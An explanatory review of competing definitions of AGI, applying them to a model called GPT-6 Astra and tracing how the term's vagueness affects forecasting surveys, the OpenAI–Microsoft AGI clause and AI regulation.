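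They start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", but they do not turn it into a test. They write that any exact threshold would be arbitrary and that people can recognise clear cases without one, for example that a person has general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not. They compare such cases, including imaginary aliens and oracles, to work out what the concept requires. They conclude that a machine does not have to be perfect or master every task, because no individual person meets either standard. It also does not have to think as humans do or surpass them.

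Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The first covers basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The second, expert tier covers olympiad medals, doctoral-level work in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, superhuman tier covers revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. They say LLMs have reached the first two, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. They conclude that "insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current LLMs do, too."

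The lack of an exact threshold is not a serious weakness, since the Amazon is clearly a forest even though nobody can say how many trees make one. But LLMs are not a clear case. They can win an olympiad medal and also miscount the coffee mugs in a picture, a combination nobody had seen until recently.

The argument is an inference to the best explanation, the same kind of reasoning that Maudlin uses to reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose a new employee answers a tax question, drafts a contract and repairs a spreadsheet, and after each success a colleague says she must have memorised that one. Competence soon becomes the simpler explanation. Chen and colleagues think many sceptics about AI are like this colleague. They describe scaling back a sceptical hypothesis after each success as "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

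That is a fair criticism of sceptics who never say what would change their minds. But memorisation explains an LLM's success more plausibly than an employee's, unless the success is something new, such as an original proof. The best explanation also has to account for failures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, models gave textbook answers to altered riddles, which is easier to explain by familiarity with similar material than by general intelligence.

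### Embodiment, autonomy and learning

Chen and colleagues reply to several objections, including the claim that intelligence requires a body. They write that people would call an alien intelligent even if it had no body and communicated only by radio. They also mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. They think this requirement reflects "an anthropocentric bias", or a bias towards human standards.

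Daniel Story, commenting on the Daily Nous post about the article, found this puzzling because Chen and colleagues had defined AGI by what humans can do. Humans can control their movements, so the alien might be intelligent but would not have AGI under their definition. Chen and colleagues could answer that movement is not a cognitive task, or that "almost all" allows for a few failures. Either answer involves choosing which human tasks count, and someone who included nursing and cooking could reach the opposite conclusion without being biased.

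Chen and colleagues accept that LLMs do not form their own goals or act unprompted as people do. Even coding agents usually wait for a user to give them a task. But Chen and colleagues argue that intelligence does not require autonomy, and compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine as a system that answers accurately, but only when asked.

Will Conner, another commenter, thought the reply far too brief. He described a plausible rival view that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between fields, form new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapt as it pursues them. On that view, answering questions well is not enough. He also objected that Hawking is a poor model for a machine with no body or goals of its own, because Hawking had both.

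The oracle is also a weak example because a system that answers every question accurately and does nothing else could be Block's look-up table. Whether the oracle is intelligent may depend on how it finds its answers, but Chen and colleagues want to judge machines without looking inside them.

Conner's condition also needs refining, because choosing a goal is different from working out how to reach it. A butler who only follows instructions may still show great intelligence in planning a dinner for forty people. AI agents also set themselves intermediate goals, and in the ARC-AGI-3 games they have to discover what counts as winning. They have no lasting purposes of their own, but that seems to be a matter of motivation more than intelligence.

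Critics object that children learn a concept from a few examples, while LLMs need vast amounts of data. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who needed only a year. The two do play equally well, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent. The reply therefore works only for people who already think that intelligence is the ability a learner ends up with.

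Elisa Freschi, also commenting on the post, argued that the difference in data is so large that babies and LLMs must learn in different ways. She may be right, but it is unclear which part of human development an LLM's training should be compared with. A baby's brain is the product of a long evolution, so the training might correspond partly to that evolution and partly to childhood. LLMs are very slow learners if all of their training counts as childhood. But if most of it counts as evolution, it is fairer to compare how fast a trained model and a person learn something new, and GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than most of the people who finished them.

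Kenny Easwaran questioned Chen and colleagues' assumption that humans have general intelligence. They set aside the view that nothing has it as too remote from most discussion of AI, and suggest that Turing would have agreed with them. Easwaran was not convinced, because Turing had a precise idea of a universal computer but may never have applied it to intelligence. Someone who shares Alison Gopnik's view that general intelligence does not exist could accept that LLMs have it "insofar as" people do, and still deny that any machine is AGI. Magnus, in *Turing cycles*, likewise says his bigger problem is with the question itself.

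### The sceptics' reply

In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of changing what AGI means. They say the term originally meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and people later weakened it to mean good benchmark results or the ability to do paid work. They are right that Goertzel emphasised open-ended learning. But Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about replacing people in industrial and military work, so the economic meaning is as old as the term.

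Quattrociocchi and colleagues mainly argue that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 study, psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort photographs they had never seen, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues say this does not mean the birds could reason flexibly about anything else.

They also describe a 2025 experiment in which people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources. The verdicts often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while LLMs tended to give confident verdicts even if the text they received pointed out the uncertainty.

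The news experiment is more informative than the pigeon example because it found a difference in behaviour. A tester can tell that an LLM is overconfident from its answers, without a theory of how it works inside. The result is a reason to test behaviour more thoroughly, and it does not show that behaviour is the wrong kind of evidence.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The estimate is weak evidence about AI's intelligence, because productivity also depends on how quickly firms adopt a technology and what they use it for. Marcus himself objected to economic definitions of AGI in an earlier essay because they mix "facts about capital and wages with cognition".

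Part of the reply is now out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down AI's solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of the problems were obscure. Obscurity cannot explain GPT-6 Astra's improvement to a bound on gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years. They also said the models mostly recombined known techniques, which may still be true, but so does much human mathematics. Their complaint that LLMs are unreliable in unfamiliar conditions is better supported, since Epoch AI found careless mistakes when it tested Astra on its own research.

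### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, discussed AGI in an interview recorded before the announcement and in a press briefing, with different degrees of caution. "In some ways I would say we're into the AGI era now," he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

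At the briefing, Brockman said that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, adding, "I think it might be about this model." He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Siegler notes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing." When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said AGI had become "a mission concept or spiritual concept." According to StudioMeyer, he then gave his personal view: "I do think we're there." The AGI Society credits this remark to the Stratechery interview, but it seems to come from the briefing.

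When a Stratechery interviewer suggested that AGI might require an LLM that keeps learning, Brockman answered that the real question was whether a system could learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He said it did not matter whether the model itself changed or wrote notes. He did not say how much a system would have to learn, or how anyone would measure that learning.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was less cautious. On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia made the chips used to train Astra and invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). OpenAI's own launch posts did not mention AGI. On the day of Huang's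 post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution.

Huang's September post did not define AGI, and he had made such claims before using different definitions. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI was already here, Fortune (2026) reported. Fridman had defined it as AI that could start a technology business and make it worth $1 billion, which very few people have done. In August Huang told investors that the milestone made no sense but that AGI had arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot (2026). AGI limited to certain tasks is close to a contradiction, since the "G" stands for "general".

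In September, Fortune (2026) noted that Gary Marcus had asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang plainly did, but that does not make his claim false. Marcus also has an interest, because he has made a public bet against rapid progress in AI.

Two Australian specialists gave different reasons for doubting Brockman's claim in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He said he would eat his hat if nobody could find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Someone probably can, given how later models did on *Humanity's First Exam*. But one such failure would refute only the claim that Astra can do everything people can do. Chen and colleagues claim less than that, and an adult who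 cannot solve a puzzle that many eight-year-olds find easy still has general intelligence.

Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, objected to the standard itself. OpenAI has defined AGI both as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work and as systems "generally smarter than humans". Johnson asked which humans the second phrase meant, at which tasks and with what tools. She does not believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That is a good reason to avoid concluding confidently either that Astra is AGI or that it isn't.

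### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra with tests of general intelligence that researchers had already proposed. It listed strong results, including 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can operate a computer. With access to tools, Astra also scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions.

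Many of the proposed tests require something quite different. They include Wozniak's coffee test, Nilsson's employment test and a test in which a robot studies at university. The comparison also covers benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars. The AGI Society says that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence. For the Turing test, the society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models.

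It does the same for the Lovelace test, which a machine passes by creating something that its designers cannot explain from its design. This is a strange test for an LLM, because its designers cannot fully explain how it produces anything. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature article, told Johnson, who reported on it for the University of California, that "we do not understand why we were successful". A machine could fail the Lovelace test only because its designers understood it, even if it were as capable as one that passed.

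Counting the tests Astra passes and fails would not settle whether it is AGI. Driving safely is a narrow skill, while Nilsson's test covers thousands of jobs, so the two should not count equally. A test that nobody has run also should not be counted as a failure. Astra may be unable to control a robot, or nobody may have seriously tried to make it do so.

### The Marcus-Brundage test

One of the proposals has a clear pass mark. At the end of 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They listed ten tasks and agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality:

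- follow a new film and explain its plot and characters
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies without making things up
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
- convert written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check
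- write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays worthy of an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize

After Astra's release, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks in the bet, according to a post quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. Astra has at least made progress on two of them. It learned the ARC-AGI-3 games without instructions, though these are much simpler than most video games. OpenAI also used it to put a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations into a form that a computer could check, but the bet requires a system that can do this for any proof.

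The pass mark is very high. Three of the tasks require work good enough for a major prize, so a machine that did the other seven perfectly would still fail. Almost every person would fail too. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* also objects that several of the tasks seem to require superintelligence. The test is closer to Shane Legg's "full AGI", which includes exceptional human achievements, than to his "minimal AGI".

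Forrester, a research and advisory company, says by contrast that the first stage of AGI is now arriving. It calls this stage "competent AGI". A system at this stage works effectively in a specific domain under close supervision and can carry out related tasks over several days. It can notice gaps in its knowledge but can't reliably fill them. A system limited to one domain would still be narrow AI.

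### Applying several definitions to one claim

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones developed DAF-AGI, a procedure for examining disputes over whether AGI has been reached. Users first rate a definition of AGI on five criteria for how well it could settle a public argument. They then ask who wrote it, who benefits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may change it.

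Aguilera Briones applied the procedure to the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance, not under DeepMind's levels, the psychological tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, or Chollet's measure of learning. Under the economic definitions, the claim could not be judged without evidence that machines were replacing workers. A sixth position treats AGI as too vague for a yes-or-no answer.

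The claim relies on a performance-based definition and requires success at only "many" tasks, so it is less demanding than the phrase "a well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, require a machine to match such a person in every ability they test. A system could meet the weaker condition by being better at chess, spelling, arithmetic and a hundred other things while being unable to remember yesterday's conversation.

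Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, and acknowledges that others need to repeat it. The evidence also comes from sources published in 2024 and 2025, when machines still did badly on ARC-AGI-2, so the case against AGI on Chollet's measure was much easier to make then.

The paper predicts that better AI will not end the disagreement, because the definitions reflect different views about which achievements matter. Astra's release fits this prediction so far. Although the model succeeded on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize kept to its earlier position and declined to call it AGI. If a machine meets every definition that has a clear threshold, much of the disagreement may disappear.

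### Verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

The table applies nine definitions to GPT-6 Astra, the model Brockman and Huang were talking about. It leaves out the stronger models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since released, because their results are not evidence of what Astra can do. "Not shown" means that the available evidence does not establish that Astra meets the definition.

| Definition | Evidence required | Verdict | What is missing |
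|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Ability to attempt many tasks that nobody trained it for | Yes | Any minimum standard of performance |
| Chen and colleagues | Expert performance in several fields, judged as a whole | Yes | An agreed way to weigh failures against successes |
| Forrester's "competent AGI" | Supervised work lasting days in a specific domain | Yes | Breadth |
| DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | At least median skilled-adult performance on most cognitive tasks | Not shown | An agreed list of tasks and a comparison with skilled adults |
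| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks on ten mental abilities | Not shown | An official score, especially for long-term memory |
| ARC Prize | Ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently | Not shown | Evidence from outside simple games with fixed rules |
| OpenAI's charter | Better than people at most economically valuable work | Not shown | Results across the economy, including physical work |
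| Marcus and Brundage | Success at eight of ten tasks | Not shown | A clear pass on any of the tasks |
| Legg and Hutter | A score for reaching goals in all computable environments | None possible | A threshold, and a way to calculate the score |

None of the three definitions that Astra meets has a numerical threshold, so each leaves much to the judgement of whoever applies it. Someone who gives olympiad medals less weight than Chen and colleagues do could use their method and decide that Astra's mistakes matter more.

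Astra is probably furthest from the definition in OpenAI's own charter, since it acceptably completed only 20.8% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that OpenAI also left GDPval, its benchmark for economically valuable work, out of the launch materials. A GDPval score would be more relevant to the charter's definition than a score on a set of games, though even a high one would not prove that Astra outperforms people at most work.

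Some of the missing evidence could be gathered with existing systems. OpenAI could publish a GDPval score, and independent graders could test Astra on the ten abilities chosen by Hendrycks and colleagues. Testing against DeepMind's definition would take more work, because someone would have to choose the tasks and then pay many skilled adults to do them.

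## How does the definition change forecasts, contracts and laws?

Forecasts, contracts and laws need a firmer definition of AGI than debates about GPT-6 Astra do, because someone will later have to decide whether the forecast came true or the rule applies. Forecasts for AGI and closely related milestones range from 2027 to 2116, and some of that difference comes from wording alone. OpenAI and Microsoft revised a clause about AGI for several years before dropping it, and the main laws on advanced AI avoid the term.

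### Two survey questions, 69 years apart

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, then the largest survey of its kind. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It gave a 50% chance of "full automation of labour" by 2116, which exists when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers.

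This is puzzling because an occupation consists largely of tasks. If machines can do everything a surgeon does, and do it better and more cheaply, they can do the surgeon's job. High-level machine intelligence therefore seems to guarantee full automation, and for any year t a consistent forecaster should accept that

P(full automation by t) ≥ P(high-level machine intelligence by t)

The survey produced the opposite order. Even for a 10% chance, the dates were 2027 for high-level machine intelligence and 2037 for full automation. Respondents were told in both questions to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone used them that way, so slow adoption by employers should not have affected the answers.

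Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Before the question about full automation, respondents were asked when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to go. It is harder to agree that machines will do "every task" some day while picturing a surgeon at work. Some people may also have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or considered adoption despite the instructions. Only the question about tasks asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

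The gap also appeared before 2023, in a 2016 survey of 352 researchers reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The forecast date was 2061 for high-level machine intelligence and 2138 for full automation, 122 years after the survey.

The format of the question also affected the forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how likely high-level machine intelligence was by certain years, and the other half when its likelihood would reach certain levels. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years and the second group's after 17, although both had read the same definition. The published forecast of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

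Using an easier definition seems to have changed forecasts little, though it should have made the predicted dates earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked when AI would be able to do "every or almost every task" that people can currently do. Respondents gave a 50% chance of this by 2060, almost the same date as surveys with stricter wording produced in 2016 and 2022. Different people answered each survey, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that respondents were reacting more to a general idea of very capable AI than to the exact conditions.

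The 2023 dates are now mainly of historical interest. The same researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. About three years later, OpenAI announced a solution to the one on the equations for fluid flow.

### Forecasts made in 2026

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, has two questions about when general AI will arrive, each with about 1,800 or 1,900 forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The table compares the median dates from these sources with those from the 2023 survey.

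| Forecast | What would count | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weaker question | One system that passes tests of conversation, language, school mathematics and a video game | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, stronger question | One system that passes a harder Turing test, assembles a model car and answers academic and programming questions | November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | A system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
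| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |
| Grace and colleagues, every task | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, every occupation | Machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

The Metaculus questions resemble exams, with a list of tests that a machine must pass. The stronger question, as copied on the prediction site Manifold under the title *When will the first general AI system be devised*, includes a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio while the judges try to expose the machine. A machine could pass every test on the list without being able to do anyone's job. Because assembling a model car is one of the tests, a machine that couldn't do it would fail even if it could do all the world's office work.

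The Forecasting Research Institute's standard is based on work tasks and is much harder to meet. A commercially available system must beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, whereas Grace and colleagues required machines to be cheaper than people. The 2047 forecasts from the superforecasters and the earlier survey are therefore for quite different events.

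The 2030 and 2047 forecasts came from different groups, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the definitions and how much from the forecasters. The gap between the two Metaculus questions is better evidence about definitions because both draw on the same website's users. In October 2025, the median forecast was October 2027 for the weaker question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and June 2033 for the stronger one. By the second half of 2026, the median for the weaker question had moved by about six weeks and the median for the stronger one by more than two and a half years.

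One possible reason is that the weaker question requires a system with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, and developers normally train LLMs on far more internet text than this limit would allow. The question's forecast date may partly reflect how long it will take someone to build and test a system that meets this condition, which has little to do with how general AI has become.

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are also conditional. The panel first estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half its members would agree that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. Assuming that this would happen, the panellists then gave a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. An expert who gave the median answer to both questions would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance would reach 50% only when the conditional chance reached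 62.5%, sometime between 2050 and 2065. The panel was also predicting agreement that AGI exists, which may come years after AGI is built.

These dates may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most and AI experts had underestimated it less. For example, experts in the institute's own survey predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. Before the survey had closed, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This record is a good reason to discount slow forecasts for the next year or two, but we can't tell from it how many years to take off a forecast of 2047.

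Some forecasts don't define AGI. The last of nine predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, is just "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich grades the previous year's predictions and requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check. The prediction came true in 2023 by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard of breadth, but by the Forecasting Research Institute's standard it would need AI to advance far faster than most of the panel expects.

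### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

A vague definition of AGI can cause arguments over forecasts, but in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft it also affected commercial rights. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the developer and blogger Willison (2026), traces the wording from that announcement onward. Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, explains the clause as a safeguard for OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity, since AGI would be too important to belong to one company.

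OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI. The only public definition was in the company's charter, which referred to outperforming people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would therefore have interpreted a vague phrase in a dispute where it stood to gain from one answer and Microsoft from the other.

A 2023 agreement, which the companies had not disclosed, reportedly added a financial test. According to documents described by The Information, a technology news site, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had the ability to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The test makes sense as protection for investors, who would keep their rights to the technology until it could repay them in full. But the two sides could dispute whether OpenAI had met it, because the "ability" to generate profits is a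 projection rather than a total of profits already made.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed who would decide whether AGI had been reached. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's models and products until AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. The panel stopped OpenAI from deciding the question in its own favour, but the experts still needed a definition to apply. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies said the contractual definition had not changed.

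Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the agreement. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The share is 20%, according to the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

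The announcement never mentions AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was no longer in force, and Greg Brockman confirmed this at the Astra briefing in September. Tech Trenches, a technology newsletter, quotes him as saying that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". Because the companies chose dates, such as 2032, that a court can easily check, they no longer had to agree on what AGI is or wait for a panel to decide.

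### Laws that avoid the term

Official documents sometimes define AGI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to acquire AGI. It described AGI as "as good as or better than" human abilities in all cognitive domains, but also said AGI "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A machine that only equalled people would meet only the first part of this description. The recommendation imposed no duties, so nobody had to resolve the contradiction.

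Lawmakers who wanted to impose duties chose terms other than AGI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI models", which display "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. This resembles a definition of AGI without the comparison to people. It covers many existing LLMs, so their developers have to document them now, whether or not the models match human intelligence.

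For its stricter rules, the Act adds a number. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. For most LLMs, a standard estimate of the computation is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, called parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the limit. With 17 trillion tokens it would be just over.

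A developer can do this calculation before training starts and a regulator can check it against the records, which no test of intelligence allows. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses the same approach, with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and extra duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But a compute threshold measures how much computation was used to train a model, not what the model can do. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold can match an older one above it. The EU partly allows for this by letting the Commission designate models trained with less compute on the basis of their capabilities.

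The US government took a different approach in an executive order of June 2026, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). The order applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency identifies through classified tests. Testing capabilities comes closer to measuring the dangers that worry governments. Keeping the tests secret prevents developers from training for them, but also from checking whether their models are covered. The order gives officials little to enforce, because developers choose whether to let agencies examine a model for up to 30 days before a broad release, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

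The EU's powers are compulsory, but they apply after a model is on sale. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, including its source code, if the developer's documentation is inadequate or a scientific panel raises an alarm. None of these rules depends on whether a model is AGI, so Brockman's claim about Astra created no new duties under them. OpenAI's narrower cybersecurity label had more effect. After deciding that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own safety framework, the company slowed the release and blocked the model's most advanced hacking abilities for ordinary users.

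### Do companies choose definitions that suit them?

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones argues that whoever defines AGI also decides when a company can say AGI has arrived. The paper compares a definition written by an AI company to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. The standard may be sound, but outsiders have good reason to want someone else to check it.

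Some of the evidence fits this suspicion well. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in February 2025 that true AGI would mean 10% economic growth, when Microsoft still stood to lose rights if OpenAI achieved AGI. METR's *AGI*, a short survey of definitions, lists this as 10% growth in world GDP, which would be far above anything in modern history. Few milestones would have preserved Microsoft's rights for longer. OpenAI also left GDPval, its own test of valuable work, out of the Astra launch, which is what one would expect from a company choosing its evidence.

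The timing of OpenAI's claim suggests that contractual gain was not the main motive. Tech Trenches notes that, before April 2026, a finding of AGI would have ended OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft. OpenAI therefore had a direct financial reason to declare AGI in those years, but did not. Brockman welcomed the "AGI era" 129 days after the new agreement removed that reason.

There are other explanations for the delay. From October 2025, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel, which might have rejected it in public. A remark with no legal effect carries much less risk. Astra was also more capable than the models before it. OpenAI had other financial interests in September too, since it had raised money in March at a valuation of $852 billion and confidentially filed in June to sell shares to the public. Tech Trenches and Huxiu both decline to infer a motive from the order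 of events, which is fair, because the dates fit both a sales pitch and a sincere opinion that Brockman had only then become free to give.

OpenAI's leaders do not seem to have agreed on a message. Huxiu reports that within about ten days of Brockman's remark, the chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI was not quite at AGI but that by the end of 2026 it would have an internal system he would call AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said it was 80% of the way there. If the three executives had been using one self-serving definition, they would probably have given the same answer.

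A company can also benefit from leaving AGI undefined. Nvidia had no AGI clause to gain from, but Gary Marcus still objected to Jensen Huang's announcement. In a reply quoted by Forrester, Marcus wrote that it came with "no evidence and no definitions" and was an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". A claim without a definition may impress investors and customers, and nobody can prove it false.

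## Should the term AGI be dropped, replaced or made more precise?

Some researchers want to drop the term "AGI", some would keep it as a rough description, and others would replace it with names for more specific events. "AGI" still works as a name for a general direction, but it is a poor choice for a forecast, a rule or an announcement.

### The case for dropping it

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that AGI is a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The differences between them hardly mattered in the early 2000s, because every AI system was far from meeting any of the definitions and "AGI" meant something much more capable than a spam filter. If AI had then improved evenly across tasks, machines might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, AI systems became much better at some tasks than others, and the best ones now satisfy some definitions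 and fall well short of others.

Three people can discuss AGI without noticing that one means OpenAI's o3 model with access to tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without people, and the third means a conscious machine that works exactly like a human brain. GPT-6 Astra, for example, meets the definition that Chen and colleagues used in Nature, but nobody has shown that it meets the one in OpenAI's charter.

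Toner accepts that vague words such as "love" and "justice" are useful as long as listeners understand roughly what the speaker means. She would drop "AGI" because listeners no longer understand it even roughly. She suggests that anyone predicting a fundamental change should name the event that would cause it, and that anyone who just means AI far beyond today's could say "superintelligence". That word may not work for long, since by her own argument it will also mislead people once machines get close to superintelligence. One reader replied that misleading definitions of it were already appearing.

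Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors object to AGI as a goal more than as a word. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, they describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- People assume that they share a goal because they share a word.
- Vague concepts lead to badly designed experiments.
- Researchers present political and ethical choices as purely technical ones.
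- Money, fashion or luck decides which goals researchers pursue.
- Researchers call a system "general" and put off deciding what it is for.
- The communities and academic fields that AI affects have little say in its goals.

They would prefer many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. They don't think a better definition of AGI would be enough, though they credit Morris and colleagues with separating disagreements that others had conflated. They argue that people often like AGI as a goal because it gives the field one grand aim, which conflicts with having many. They also expect the words "intelligence" and "general" to attract hype however carefully anyone defines them.

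This is a good argument against organising research around AGI. Researchers building a tumour detector can tell whether they are succeeding, but researchers building AGI may not be able to. But changing the vocabulary would not remove most of the traps. Companies would still chase high scores on famous benchmarks, for instance. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that if the field must have a single goal, it should be to benefit human beings, which is a worthier aim than AGI but even vaguer.

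The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). The explosion of the atomic bomb was unmistakable and its effects were immediate, but they expect neither to be true of AGI. They argue that even a very capable system would take decades to transform the economy, as electricity and computers did, because firms have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise their work.

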